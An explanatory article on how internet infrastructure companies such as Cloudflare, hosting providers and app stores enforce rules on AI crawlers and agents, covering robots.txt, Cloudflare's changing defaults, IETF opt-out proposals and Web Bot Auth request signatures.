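# Internet infrastructure companies as enforcers of rules on AI conduct

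## The companies between AI systems and the web, and the rules they apply

Infrastructure companies, such as hosting providers, content delivery networks (CDNs) and app stores, are firms that others need in order to publish or reach something online. A newspaper with a website rents space from a hosting provider, whose machines store and run websites and online services. It will often also use a CDN, a network of servers that receives requests for the website and can answer or refuse them before they reach it. The developer of a phone app needs an app store to distribute it.

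Internet infrastructure companies have long blocked spam and malicious software. In recent years they have also begun to enforce rules on AI, deciding which AI programs may read a website, which may act on it, and which AI apps reach phones. Much of this enforcement concerns crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. A growing part concerns AI agents, systems that act on websites or in apps for a user, for example by filling in forms or buying things.

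Nobody knows exactly how much traffic this involves. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) attributes 30% to 50% of web traffic to automated programs of every kind, while *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives 50% to 70%. Both ranges come from companies that sell protection against such programs, so they may be too high.

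### A crawler's request for a news page

Suppose an AI company sends a crawler to fetch an article from a newspaper that uses both a CDN and a hosting provider.

1. The crawler looks up the newspaper's domain name in the internet's address directory. A site behind a CDN lists the CDN's address there, so the requests that follow go to the CDN first.
2. The crawler fetches robots.txt, a file in which the newspaper says which crawlers it wants to keep out. The crawler's operator may stop at this point. No company has refused anything yet.
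3. The crawler requests the article. The CDN's servers examine the network address behind the request, the name the crawler gives, and technical traces of the software that sent it. The CDN can refuse here.
4. If the CDN holds a recent copy of the article, it sends that copy and the exchange is over. Otherwise it passes the request on to the hosting provider's machine.
5. The newspaper's own server may have rules against certain names or addresses, and the newspaper can refuse here. The hosting provider can also refuse, much more crudely, by suspending the whole website.

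According to Liu and colleagues, a refusal can be an error code such as "403 Forbidden", a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that people should find easy and programs hard), or a page of fake content. When the CDN refuses a request, the newspaper's server never receives it and so doesn't have to respond, but the newspaper then depends on the CDN's records to learn whom the CDN turned away.

An AI agent's request takes the same route but is harder to classify. Many agents operate a full web browser, and some run on the user's own computer, so their requests can look much like the user's own.

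### An AI app on its way to a phone

The developer of an AI app signs an app store's agreement and submits the app. The store's reviewers check it against published guidelines and can reject it. Even after approving it, the store can refuse an update or remove the app. In most countries, Apple's store is the only ordinary way to install an app on an iPhone, while Android phones also accept apps from outside Google's store.

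Most AI apps send the user's words to a model on a remote server, and a hosting provider or CDN can cut off that server while the app stays in the store. Sometimes an app disappears from the store while the same service stays available to anyone with a web browser.

The store and the hosting provider both have a contract with the firm they police. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article on companies that act as public enforcers, describes such contracts as ones in which the enforcer reserves a right to inspect the other firm and pressures or punishes it for violations. A CDN that blocks a crawler often has no contract with the crawler's operator. Its authority comes from its customer, the website.

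### What automated visitors come for

AI companies send programs to websites for training, for search, or to act for a user. OpenAI has a separate program for each purpose. GPTBot collects text for training models, OAI-SearchBot builds a search index, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's question to ChatGPT requires it. Programs that act for a user also include AI agents, which may place orders as well as read pages.

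A website's owner might want to admit search crawlers, which may bring readers, and block training crawlers, which probably won't. This is easy as long as each crawler has one purpose and its operator is truthful about it. It doesn't work for mixed-use crawlers such as Google's Googlebot, which collect pages for both search and AI training. Google lets owners opt out of AI training by listing the name Google-Extended in robots.txt. However, no crawler visits under that name, so a CDN can't enforce the opt-out by blocking one, and the opt-out depends on how Google uses the pages it has already collected.

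Liu and colleagues point out that even when a bot fetches a page only to answer a user's question, the page could end up in training data if the company later trains on its conversation logs.

### A request in robots.txt and a refusal at the CDN

A robots.txt file can be as short as this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

In the first two lines, the site's owner asks GPTBot to stay away from the whole site. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file does not name, and in the last line the owner asks those crawlers to keep out of one folder.

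A robots.txt file works only if the crawler's operator identifies the crawler by its true name and obeys the lines that apply to that name. In *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the technical standard for these files, Koster, Illyes and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advise owners who want to control access to use a real security measure. But if that measure also blocks requests for robots.txt, with an error such as 403, the standard allows a crawler to treat the site as having no rules.

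Many crawler operators obey robots.txt. Liu and colleagues set up their own websites to test which crawlers followed it. GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and the crawler of the web archive Common Crawl did, but Bytespider, from the Chinese company ByteDance, did not. But 59% of the 203 professional artists surveyed in the same project had never heard of robots.txt, and some hosting services do not let their customers edit the file.

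A CDN that recognises a crawler can refuse to send it the page whether or not the crawler's operator cooperates, though recognising the crawler is a separate difficulty.

US courts have begun to consider the legal significance of this difference. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had broken this rule by ignoring robots.txt. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. Goldman adds that the ruling covers only this statute and leaves open whether ignoring the file could be trespass.

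Claims based on active blocking have done better, though not in every court. In July 2026 the same New York court dismissed some of the forum Reddit's claims against SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and the AI search company Perplexity, but let its main claims under that statute proceed. Reddit alleges that the two companies got around SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping automated programs out of its search results. According to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court held that a measure can control access even if it stops only machines and lets people through. Reddit still has to prove its allegations. Eleven days earlier, a federal court in California had dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi over the same system, as PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports. The New York court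 treated that case as different because Google, unlike Reddit, had not set out the terms of its licences. For now, the statute may help US websites that block crawlers, but it offers little help to those that rely on robots.txt alone.

### Kinds of conduct rule

A conduct rule governs what an AI system or its operator may do. Infrastructure companies apply five kinds of conduct rules, which differ considerably in where a breach is visible.

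- Identify yourself. An operator breaks this rule by, for example, giving a crawler the name of an ordinary browser. The evidence is in the request itself, if the CDN can read it.
- Obey refusals. A crawler breaks this rule by fetching pages that robots.txt closes to it, and the site's traffic records show the visits.
- Do not train. The breach happens inside the AI company, after the page has left the website.
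- Pay. A CDN can hold a page back until the operator pays, as in Cloudflare's scheme Pay per crawl, in which a site charges a crawler for each page it fetches.
- Do not harm people. An app that makes sexual images of real people breaks this rule. The evidence lies in what the app produces, and someone has to judge it.

The rule against training is the hardest to enforce at the point of access. Liu and colleagues note that a website's owner can neither enforce nor verify a company's promise not to train on pages it crawled for search. As a substitute, CDNs block the crawlers they associate with training. This fails when an operator lies about a crawler's identity or purpose, so much of the enforcement against training depends on the rule about identification.

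Rules against harm need different enforcers than rules on crawling. A CDN can't tell from a crawler's request whether the crawler's operator also has an image generator that produces abusive images. An app store can test the app, and a hosting provider can act on complaints about a service it hosts.

### How much of the web stands behind Cloudflare

The effect of a CDN's rule depends on how many websites use that CDN. Cloudflare is the largest, and published figures for its share range from 14.5% to 83.9%, depending on what is counted.

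In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) looked up the address records of the million most popular domains, which connect each domain name to a machine, and matched the addresses to the companies that own them. One domain can have several records, so this count gives more weight to companies that assign several addresses to each site. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026) counts websites instead, including many that are not popular.

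| Cloudflare's share | What the figure counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 40.0% | Address records of the top million domains, where the researchers could match an owner | February 2026 |
| 37.6% | All address records found for the top million domains | February 2026 |
| 14.5% | All address records found for the top thousand domains | February 2026 |
| 22.7% | All websites in the W3Techs survey, as Fayolle and colleagues quote it | May 2026 |
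| 23.9% | All websites in the W3Techs survey | 16 July 2026 |
| 83.9% | Only websites whose reverse proxy (a server in front of the site, such as a CDN's) W3Techs knows | 16 July 2026 |

The 83.9% is Cloudflare's share of sites with a known reverse proxy, so it leaves out the many sites without one. Counts of all websites are a better guide to the reach of a Cloudflare rule, and they suggest a little under a quarter. Gundelach and colleagues tested each of the 10,000 most popular sites and found 2,128 on Cloudflare's network, which is close to the W3Techs figure.

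Among the top thousand domains, Amazon leads with 32.0% of the records, more than twice Cloudflare's share. Gundelach and colleagues think owners of smaller sites choose Cloudflare for its free and cheap plans, which have bot detection on by default. If so, Cloudflare's choices most affect owners who, like the artists surveyed by Liu and colleagues, may not know their settings.

### Tests for a private enforcer

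Lawyers studied this kind of enforcement well before the web existed. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer, such as an accountant who refuses to sign a client's false accounts. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, carried the analysis over to the internet. Kraakman gave four conditions under which the law should compel a gatekeeper to act:

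1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and wherever else the wrongdoer could turn.
4. Legal rules can lead the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties. Gundelach and colleagues, for example, visited only public home pages for research, but Cloudflare's sites blocked them 37% of the time in at least one of four browser set-ups.

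Most blocking of AI crawlers is voluntary, and CDNs have a reason to do it because they sell it. Under the second condition of Kraakman's test, that incentive weakens the case for compelling them, but it also raises the question of whose interests they have in mind when they choose what to block.

Infrastructure companies differ in how well they meet the condition about reliability. A crawler's operator cannot switch to a more lenient CDN, because the website chooses the CDN. The operator of a harmful AI service chooses its own hosting provider and can move to another if one refuses. App developers are in between, because they have few other stores to choose from but can usually offer their service through a website.

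Kraakman's conditions concern whether a gatekeeper can enforce rules. Three terms are useful for discussing whether it should have that power.

A rule-maker has legitimacy when those bound by its rules have good reason to accept its authority. An app developer has at least agreed to the app store's terms, even if they had little choice, whereas a crawler's operator has not agreed to the CDN's rules. The CDN's best claim to legitimacy is that the website's owner wanted the block, but this claim is weaker if the owner never decided whether to block crawlers.

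An enforcer is accountable if it must explain its decisions, can be made to correct them and faces consequences for them. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that private gatekeepers do work that traditionally belongs to public bodies but are not bound by the norms of public service. Laidlaw also objects that the older theory of gatekeepers treats the people subject to them only as possible wrongdoers, when those people have rights, including free expression and privacy.

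Enforcement is captured when it serves the enforcer, the firms it polices or another interested party instead of those the rule should protect. This can happen without bad faith. Cloudflare sells websites tools to block crawlers and also runs a scheme through which crawlers pay for access, so stricter blocking could help its business whether or not it helps the websites.

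## Writing the rule and setting the default

Suppose a newspaper wants readers from search engines but does not want its articles in AI training data. A CDN cannot enforce that wish as it stands, because its servers need to know which crawlers to refuse and on which pages. The company turns the wish into a rule in five steps:

1. It defines a kind of conduct, such as crawling for AI training.
2. It decides which known crawlers fit the definition.
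3. It offers website owners a setting, such as "allow" or "block".
4. It converts each owner's setting into lines in robots.txt, a block on its own servers, or both.
5. It picks a default, the setting that applies to owners who don't choose one.

A site owner chooses a setting, but the company defines and enforces it, and its definitions can matter as much as the owner's choice. In *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare (2026) defines search as collecting or indexing content to answer questions about it later. That covers an index used to write AI answers as well as one used to list links. So a newspaper that allows search but refuses training may still find its articles summarised by a chatbot.

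A site owner who blocks AI training also relies on Cloudflare's judgement about which crawlers are collecting training data. In its BotBase database, Cloudflare labels each bot with one or more of eleven behaviours, from search to price scraping. According to its documentation page *Block AI Bots*, blocking a behaviour blocks the verified bots with that label, which Cloudflare has identified and accepted, and some unverified bots that seem to behave the same way.

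### What owners do when left to choose

The default matters because few site owners seem to make a choice. In July 2025 Cloudflare found that only 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains on its network had a robots.txt file. About 3% of the 10,000 (7.8% of those with the file) disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler.

Popular sites have staff who could write such a file. Liu and colleagues followed 51,605 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular for the two years to October 2024. Somewhat over 10% came to refuse AI crawlers by name in robots.txt. A few later removed the refusal, probably because they had sold a licence to an AI company. Other ways of refusing were rarer. Among the top 10,000 domains, the researchers found 17 with a "noai" tag, a label in a page's code that asks AI companies not to train on it.

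Professional artists have more reason than most to object to AI training on their work, and less technical help. Liu and colleagues surveyed artists and examined more than 1,100 artists' websites to learn which hosting services the artists used and how much control those services gave them. Of the surveyed artists who had never heard of robots.txt, 75% said they would use it once they knew what it did. Squarespace offers a switch for refusing AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists with sites there had turned it on.

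One figure measures what artists said in a survey they would do, and the other measures the setting they actually used, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Some of the Squarespace artists may have had no objection to AI training. Others may have thought the switch useless, since most of the surveyed artists did not trust AI companies to respect robots.txt. But many had probably never seen the switch. If Squarespace had turned it on by default for every site, most of the other 83% might well have left it on, including some who had no objection to training.

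A host's default matters even more where customers cannot edit robots.txt, because they cannot change the default unless the host offers a separate setting for it.

### How Cloudflare's rules changed

Cloudflare has revised its rules on AI crawlers at least once a year since 2024. Customers have been able to block them with one click since July 2024, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. Cloudflare promoted the block as an "easy button", but Fortune (2024) reported that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, also considered it a blunt instrument. Some website owners wanted to refuse every AI crawler, while others wanted to admit those whose operators paid for a licence or might cite the site in a chatbot's answer.

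The button also did less than its name suggested. It stopped crawlers that collected pages only for training, and let through mixed-use crawlers.

In July 2025 Cloudflare made blocking AI crawlers, which it had previously offered as an option, the default for new domains. It argued that the old exchange, in which search engines copied pages and sent readers back, had collapsed because AI crawlers took the text and sent nobody back. Owners of new domains now had to change a setting only if they wanted to let the crawlers in.

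That September Cloudflare added Content Signals, a way to state in robots.txt what a crawler may do with a page after fetching it. By then, as Cloudflare (2025) announced, more than 3.8 million domains were using its managed robots.txt, a file that the company writes for them. The new line in that file looked like this:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no
```

A third field covers using a page as input for an AI system's answer. Leaving out a field, as Cloudflare did with this one, means the owner has expressed no preference about that use.

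In July 2026 Cloudflare began testing a fourth field, for how much of a page a bot may keep and reshare. The strictest value, "immediate", lets a bot interact with the page but not store anything. "Reference" lets it index and excerpt the page with a link back, and "full" lets it summarise and reproduce the page. Cloudflare then added "reference" to the file of every customer who had turned on the managed version. Those customers had agreed to let Cloudflare write a file for them, but they had not necessarily thought about excerpts before their websites began publishing a preference about them.

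The same month, Cloudflare replaced its single block with separate controls for three categories: Search, Agent and Training. The controls are also available on free plans. The Agent category includes both ChatGPT-User and AI models that operate a browser.

Owners could allow each category, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with advertisements. This helped owners who wanted search engines and assistants to find their sites but did not want to supply training data. It did not solve the problem of crawlers that belong to two categories at once.

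### Bot Preference Sync

Cloudflare's next change concerned mismatches in which a site owner's robots.txt refuses a crawler but Cloudflare's servers let it in. In *Say it once* (Lee, August 2026), which announced a feature called Bot Preference Sync, the company warned that some crawlers treat such a mismatch as a reason to ignore the owner's stated preference or to try to get around a block.

Bot Preference Sync removes most of these contradictions by producing both layers from one setting. When an owner refuses training, Cloudflare adds the names of the relevant crawlers to robots.txt, above the owner's existing lines, which it keeps. It also updates the names from BotBase from time to time. An owner's choice about a category therefore extends to crawlers that join the category later (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*).

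The feature is on by default for new customers. Customers who already used the managed robots.txt get a prompt to review their preferences before they switch to it.

The three settings are convenient but imprecise. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, objects that they cannot express a policy for individual crawlers. For instance, a newspaper that has licensed its articles to one AI company may want to admit that company's training crawler and refuse the rest. Bot Preference Sync does not read the custom rules where an owner might have made such an exception. Lee advises these owners to turn the sync off and write robots.txt themselves, which is reasonable for a large publisher but not much help to a small one.

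### The defaults since 15 September 2026

Published accounts of Cloudflare's current defaults disagree, largely because the company announced one set in July and another in August.

The July plan was to start on 15 September. New domains would block Training and Agent bots on pages with advertisements and allow Search bots everywhere. Cloudflare reasoned that an owner who puts an advertisement on a page wants a person to see it. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reported that existing free accounts would switch to the same defaults unless their owners opted out. Cloudflare's documentation also described the July plan, so anyone who relied on the documentation would expect new sites to block agents.

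On 21 August Lee announced a different arrangement. When an owner adds a domain, Cloudflare offers the option "I monetize from pages with ads on this domain". If the owner selects it, Training starts at a new setting, Disallow. Otherwise, Cloudflare adds no blocks or refusals. Lee did not mention any automatic change for existing free accounts.

Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026), published on the day the July plan was due to start, introduced new controls and an "Accountable" label for certain mixed-use crawlers. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, lists the four resulting settings for Training: Allow, Disallow, Block on pages with ads, and Block. Rijo also notes that the older documentation described a different outcome for the same sites and that the September post reflects current behaviour. The changes affect what an owner can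 select and are consistent with the starting values that Lee announced, so the August defaults still apply.

### A new site with advertisements

If a local newspaper that earns money from advertisements puts a new website behind Cloudflare in October 2026 and never opens the bot settings after signing up, those settings will depend on whether it selected the option about advertisements.

| Category | July plan, since replaced | Option selected | Option not selected |
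|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agent | Blocked on pages with ads | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training | Blocked on pages with ads | Disallowed on the whole site | Allowed |

The entry for agents on a site that selected the option is an inference, as Lee describes a changed default only for Training.

If the newspaper selected the option, Bot Preference Sync adds lines to its robots.txt along these lines, with many more names:

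```
# BEGIN Cloudflare Bot Preference Sync
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
# END Cloudflare Bot Preference Sync
```

GPTBot and ClaudeBot collect pages only for training, so Cloudflare also blocks them on its servers in case they ignore robots.txt. OpenAI's search crawler can still fetch pages, and so can ChatGPT-User when someone asks ChatGPT about a local story. The Google-Extended line doesn't block any crawler, so Googlebot can still fetch pages for search, and the newspaper has to rely on Google not to train on them.

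If the newspaper overlooked the option, it gets none of this protection, even though its pages are full of advertisements. Under the July plan, Cloudflare's software would have detected the advertisements. Under the August version, Cloudflare asks the owner instead. This avoids detection errors but protects only owners who notice the question.

The August version also protects more of a site that selects the option, because Disallow covers the whole domain. The July plan covered only pages with advertisements, so GPTBot could have read a newspaper's ad-free archive.

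The current default serves artists less well. An artist's portfolio often has no advertisements, because it exists to win commissions or sell prints. Its owner would have no reason to select the option, so Cloudflare would let training crawlers read the site. For such a site, the default is weaker than the block Cloudflare introduced in July 2025, though the survey by Liu and colleagues suggests that many artists would want a block.

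Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and fewer than 1% refuse search crawlers. Some owners in the 17% probably never made a choice, because new domains had started with a block for a year. The search figure is a slightly better guide to owners' preferences, since Cloudflare has not blocked search crawlers by default and owners have had to do it themselves.

### Rules shared between companies

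Cloudflare's rules apply only on its own network, and the company can change them when it likes. It announced, replaced and then extended its 2026 defaults and settings within eleven weeks. A shared rule would let a site owner state a preference once, in a form that every AI company reads the same way.

The main attempt is at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. According to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), the IETF took up the work nearly two years earlier, amid disputes between publishers and companies that crawl the web. Its AI Preferences working group, AIPREF, has split the task between two documents. One is a vocabulary that defines uses such as training. The other, *AI Preference Attachment* (IETF, 2025), explains how to attach a preference to a page, using a Content-Usage line either in robots.txt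 or in the technical information a server sends with the page.

Progress has been slow. IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and the October 2025 version of the attachment draft expired on 1 May 2026. *AIPREF Content-Usage*, a page by the website-testing company Lumar, still listed it as lapsed on 22 August, although the vocabulary was advancing. Owners were getting closer to an agreed definition of training but still had no standard way to attach their preferences about it to their content.

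On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a simpler proposal to the group. It reuses the existing format of robots.txt and adds only a special name, which stands for a use of the content and not for a crawler:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

An owner who publishes these lines asks AI companies not to train on anything except the press pages. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, explains that a new name is more practical than a new kind of line because Google's software discards any line in robots.txt that it does not recognise. Sasson also warns that nothing in an existing file counts as this opt-out, not even a rule with an asterisk. Owners who refused all crawlers years ago would therefore have to add the new lines, or have a company such as Cloudflare add them.

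The proposal quickly won support from major AI companies. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* gives their timetables as of November 2026. Anthropic has begun to implement the opt-out, OpenAI intends to do so within months, Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google is aiming for 2027. Meta has welcomed the idea without committing to it. The proposal is still an individual's draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and it will expire on 3 May 2027 unless someone revises it.

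The companies also interpret the same opt-out differently. AIPREF defines training as changing the learned parameters of a generative model, whereas OpenAI has promised to respect the opt-out for "foundational generative AI training", which sounds narrower. Google plans to treat the opt-out as a refusal of Google-Extended, which also controls whether Gemini apps may use a page to answer questions. A site owner who only wanted to stop training could therefore lose links from Gemini. Microsoft gives owners a separate control for AI answers.

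Publishers and technology companies created Really Simple Licensing (RSL) to let site owners set terms for crawlers instead of giving a plain yes or no. An owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a machine-readable licence, which might require credit or payment. The organisers launched RSL in September 2025 and published version 1.0 that December. It is an industry specification, not an IETF standard.

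All of these shared rules are requests. Kelley's opt-out is only a request to keep pages out of training, not to stop crawling them, and it does not affect pages that AI companies have already collected. Shared wording can be combined with private enforcement, as Cloudflare already does when it writes robots.txt and blocks training crawlers.

A shared rule also needs a default for sites that state no preference. Under Kelley's proposal, AI companies may treat a site that has not opted out as open to training. This avoids assuming an objection that the owner hasn't stated, but it also benefits AI companies, including Kelley's employer. Few owners write rules for AI crawlers, so the effect of the opt-out will probably depend on whether hosts and CDNs turn it on for their customers.

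### What an owner's consent can justify

A CDN that blocks crawlers can claim to act on the authority of the website's owner, who is generally free to turn visitors away and can hire someone else to do it. Cloudflare's customers can also change any of the settings, turn off Bot Preference Sync, or leave for another CDN.

That claim is weaker for a default. Owners are free to leave, but that does little to strengthen the claim, because they can't object to a setting they don't know about. Leaving would also mean replacing the CDN's other services, such as protection against attacks.

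Cloudflare's question about advertisements is a fairly sensible partial remedy, because most owners know whether they run advertisements, while many don't know what a training crawler is. But Cloudflare is inferring an owner's view of AI training from a question about income, and some owners with advertisements may be happy to have their articles in training data. Lee acknowledges that owners' interests differ, giving the example of a shop that wants AI companies to crawl and train on everything so that chatbots recommend its products.

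Some default is unavoidable, however, and starting with no blocks also has consequences. A fair test is whether the default matches what site owners would choose if someone explained the options to them. Cloudflare could ask a sample of new customers directly about AI training and publish the answers separately for sites with and without advertisements.

Even a perfect record of owners' wishes would leave out other people the rules affect. A reader who asks an AI agent to fetch a page may find that the site admits people but not agents. A small AI company may struggle to get access at all, because Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default and a new crawler first needs Cloudflare's approval. Cloudflare has warned that mixed-use crawlers give established search companies an unfair advantage, and that this tempts newcomers to hide what they are doing. It also concedes that a system based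 on identification may not work for people who need to stay anonymous.

Archives and researchers have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues traced the history of robots.txt through copies saved by the web archive Common Crawl. They also class Common Crawl's crawler as one that gathers AI training data, because AI companies train on the archive. If owners or CDNs refuse that crawler to prevent training, they also make it harder to study how the web is changing, including how many sites refuse crawlers.

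One reply is that none of these people had a right to the pages. A newspaper does not need a researcher's permission to close its archive, and an artist does not need an AI company's permission to close off their work. This seems right when a single owner makes the decision. But Cloudflare sets defaults for a network with more than a fifth of the web's domains, and changing one can change access to a great many sites whose owners have decided nothing. Owners' consent can justify the refusals they choose, but it does not give Cloudflare the same authority over the terms it sets for owners who never chose.

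The people left out have a better chance of being heard at the IETF, where anyone can join a working group's discussions. But the proposal with the most support from AI companies so far came from an employee of one of those companies, and the working group's own method for attaching preferences had been left to expire.

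## Establishing which AI system is asking

A CDN can apply a rule such as "allow search, block training" only if it can tell a search crawler from a training crawler. It can read the name a crawler gives, compare the crawler's network address with a published list, or check a cryptographic signature on the request. Names are the easiest to fake and signatures the hardest, but none of these methods identifies an operator who wants to stay anonymous.

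### Names and address lists

Most requests include a User-Agent line, in which the sender names its software. OpenAI's training crawler uses the name GPTBot, which a CDN can compare with the site's rules. But a sender can write anything in this line, so a scraper can use the name GPTBot to enter a site that admits OpenAI, or Chrome to look like a person.

Honest operators also have trouble identifying their agents. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that an agent may run on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and need to present itself as Chromium in its User-Agent header so that pages display properly. It then can't easily use the same header to tell the site that it is an agent. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, add that agents on the user's own computer share the user's home network address.

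A crawler's network address is harder to fake than its name. Operators publish the addresses their crawlers use, and a content delivery network (CDN) checks whether a request came from one of them. An impostor can copy the name of OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, but can't easily receive replies at OpenAI's addresses. The CDN can also use reverse DNS to look up which domain name belongs to an address.

Many operators rent their machines, which makes them difficult to identify by address. The cloud provider owns the addresses, and other customers may use the same ones. An operator can buy its own block, but Meunier and Major describe this as slow, expensive and dependent on specialist knowledge, and the addresses may come with a bad reputation from previous use. Address lists therefore suit large companies better than small ones.

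An operator could also give each website a password, but it would have to make an arrangement with every site it visits.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 as a way for crawlers and agents to sign their requests. The operator generates two linked keys. It signs with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to create one.

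Suppose an AI assistant at agent.example fetches a news story for a user.

1. Beforehand, the operator publishes its public key in a file at a fixed location on its own website.
2. The assistant's software signs selected parts of the request and adds three lines to it.
3. The CDN reads the operator's address from the request and fetches the key file, unless it has a recent copy.
4. The CDN checks the signature and its expiry time. The result can be verified, invalid, or unverified, which means that the CDN could not get the information it needed, perhaps because the operator's website was down.
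5. The CDN applies the newspaper's rule for that agent, such as allowing, blocking or slowing it.

A simplified signed request looks like this:

```
GET /news/flood-report
Host: newspaper.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796083200;expires=1796083500;
    keyid="ba3e64";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k9Xw2f:
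```

- `GET` and `Host` give the page and the website the assistant wants. Unsigned requests have them too.
- `Signature-Agent` gives the address where the operator publishes its keys.
- `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers, here the website's name (`@authority`), the page (`@path`) and the `Signature-Agent` line. If someone changes any of these, the check fails.
- `created` and `expires` set the period in which the signature is valid, in seconds since the start of 1970. This one lasts five minutes.
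- `keyid` is a fingerprint of the public key, which helps the CDN find the right key in a file that may hold several.
- `tag` marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature, because the same signing format has other uses.
- `Signature` contains the signature itself, much shortened here. The label `sig1` connects it to the two lines above.

The operator decides, within limits, which parts of a request to sign. If the signature omits `@path`, anyone who copies the request can reuse the signature for any page on the newspaper's site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. A signature that includes `@path` still doesn't cover the body of the request, such as the contents of an order form, unless the operator adds a separate check. This matters little for a crawler, but more for an agent that buys things.

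If the CDN checked only that it recognized the key, a crawler with a recognized key of its own could sign with it, give OpenAI's address and pass as OpenAI. Meunier and Major therefore require the CDN to confirm that the key belongs to the address in the request.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the signer controlled the private key matching the public key published at the stated address. The CDN has good reason to attribute the request to OpenAI if that address is on chatgpt.com, a domain OpenAI controls. But a valid signature that points to openai-research.example could come from an operator with no connection to OpenAI.

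A signature lets a site connect a crawler's behaviour with one operator and respond to it without blaming others who use the same cloud provider. It is not evidence of good conduct, since a crawler can sign every request and still ignore robots.txt. An operator with a bad record can also abandon its address and start again under a new one. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the system for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

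A signature does not show what the operator will do with a page. The IETF working group responsible for Web Bot Auth has excluded any vocabulary for bots' intentions from its work. An operator can help by using separate keys to sign requests from its training and search crawlers. For a crawler that serves both purposes, such as Googlebot, a signature would confirm who was asking but not whether the page would be used for training.

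The method also doesn't show whether a user authorized a request. If an agent signs a request to buy a concert ticket, the ticket seller can tell which company's software sent it, but not whether the user approved the purchase. Many agents use remote browsers, which a platform company runs on its own servers for thousands of customers, so one careless or dishonest customer can damage the reputation of all the others.

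Cloudflare is experimenting with passing information about an agent's end user to the website. Amazon intends to give each customer of its AgentCore Browser, a remote browser for agents, a separate signing key. A site could then block one AgentCore customer and admit the rest, although the key would not identify individual users.

Stolen keys are another weakness. An operator can remove a stolen key from its file, but a CDN with a saved copy of the file may keep accepting the key until that copy expires.

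### A draft standard already in use

The IETF approved the Web Bot Auth working group on 23 October 2025. The group planned to submit a specification for final review by April 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, but missed that date. At a meeting in Montreal on 4 November 2025, so many engineers questioned what problem the group was solving that the chairs set aside the detailed proposals, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025).

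The group adopted Meunier and Major's document as its own draft on 1 September 2026. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. The draft is still a work in progress and will expire on 5 March 2027 unless someone updates it.

A rival proposal, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), would let sites separate wanted bots from unwanted ones, and limit how often they visit, without tying a request to a particular sender. The agenda for the group's July meeting gave the two proposals 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026).

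Companies have started using the method before the standard is finished. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, as do the remote-browser companies Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Amazon has adopted the method for AgentCore Browser, and Shopify, Vercel and Visa have implemented it. The network company Edge nevertheless calls adoption "early and uneven", noting that Google signs requests from its browsing agent but not from Googlebot.

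Cloudflare is the most prominent company that checks signatures, but others do too. Edge offers a checking service, and EdgeOne's *Web Bot Auth* gives website owners code for checking signatures on its network. The bot-detection company Fingerprint also checks signatures, and its *Web Bot Auth* invites operators to register their agents with the company.

Most requests still carry no signature. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender, who may be a person, an honest crawler running older software, or someone trying to hide.

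### Getting onto Cloudflare's list

Web Bot Auth is designed to work between an operator and a website that have never dealt with each other. Cloudflare also requires operators to apply if they want verified bot status.

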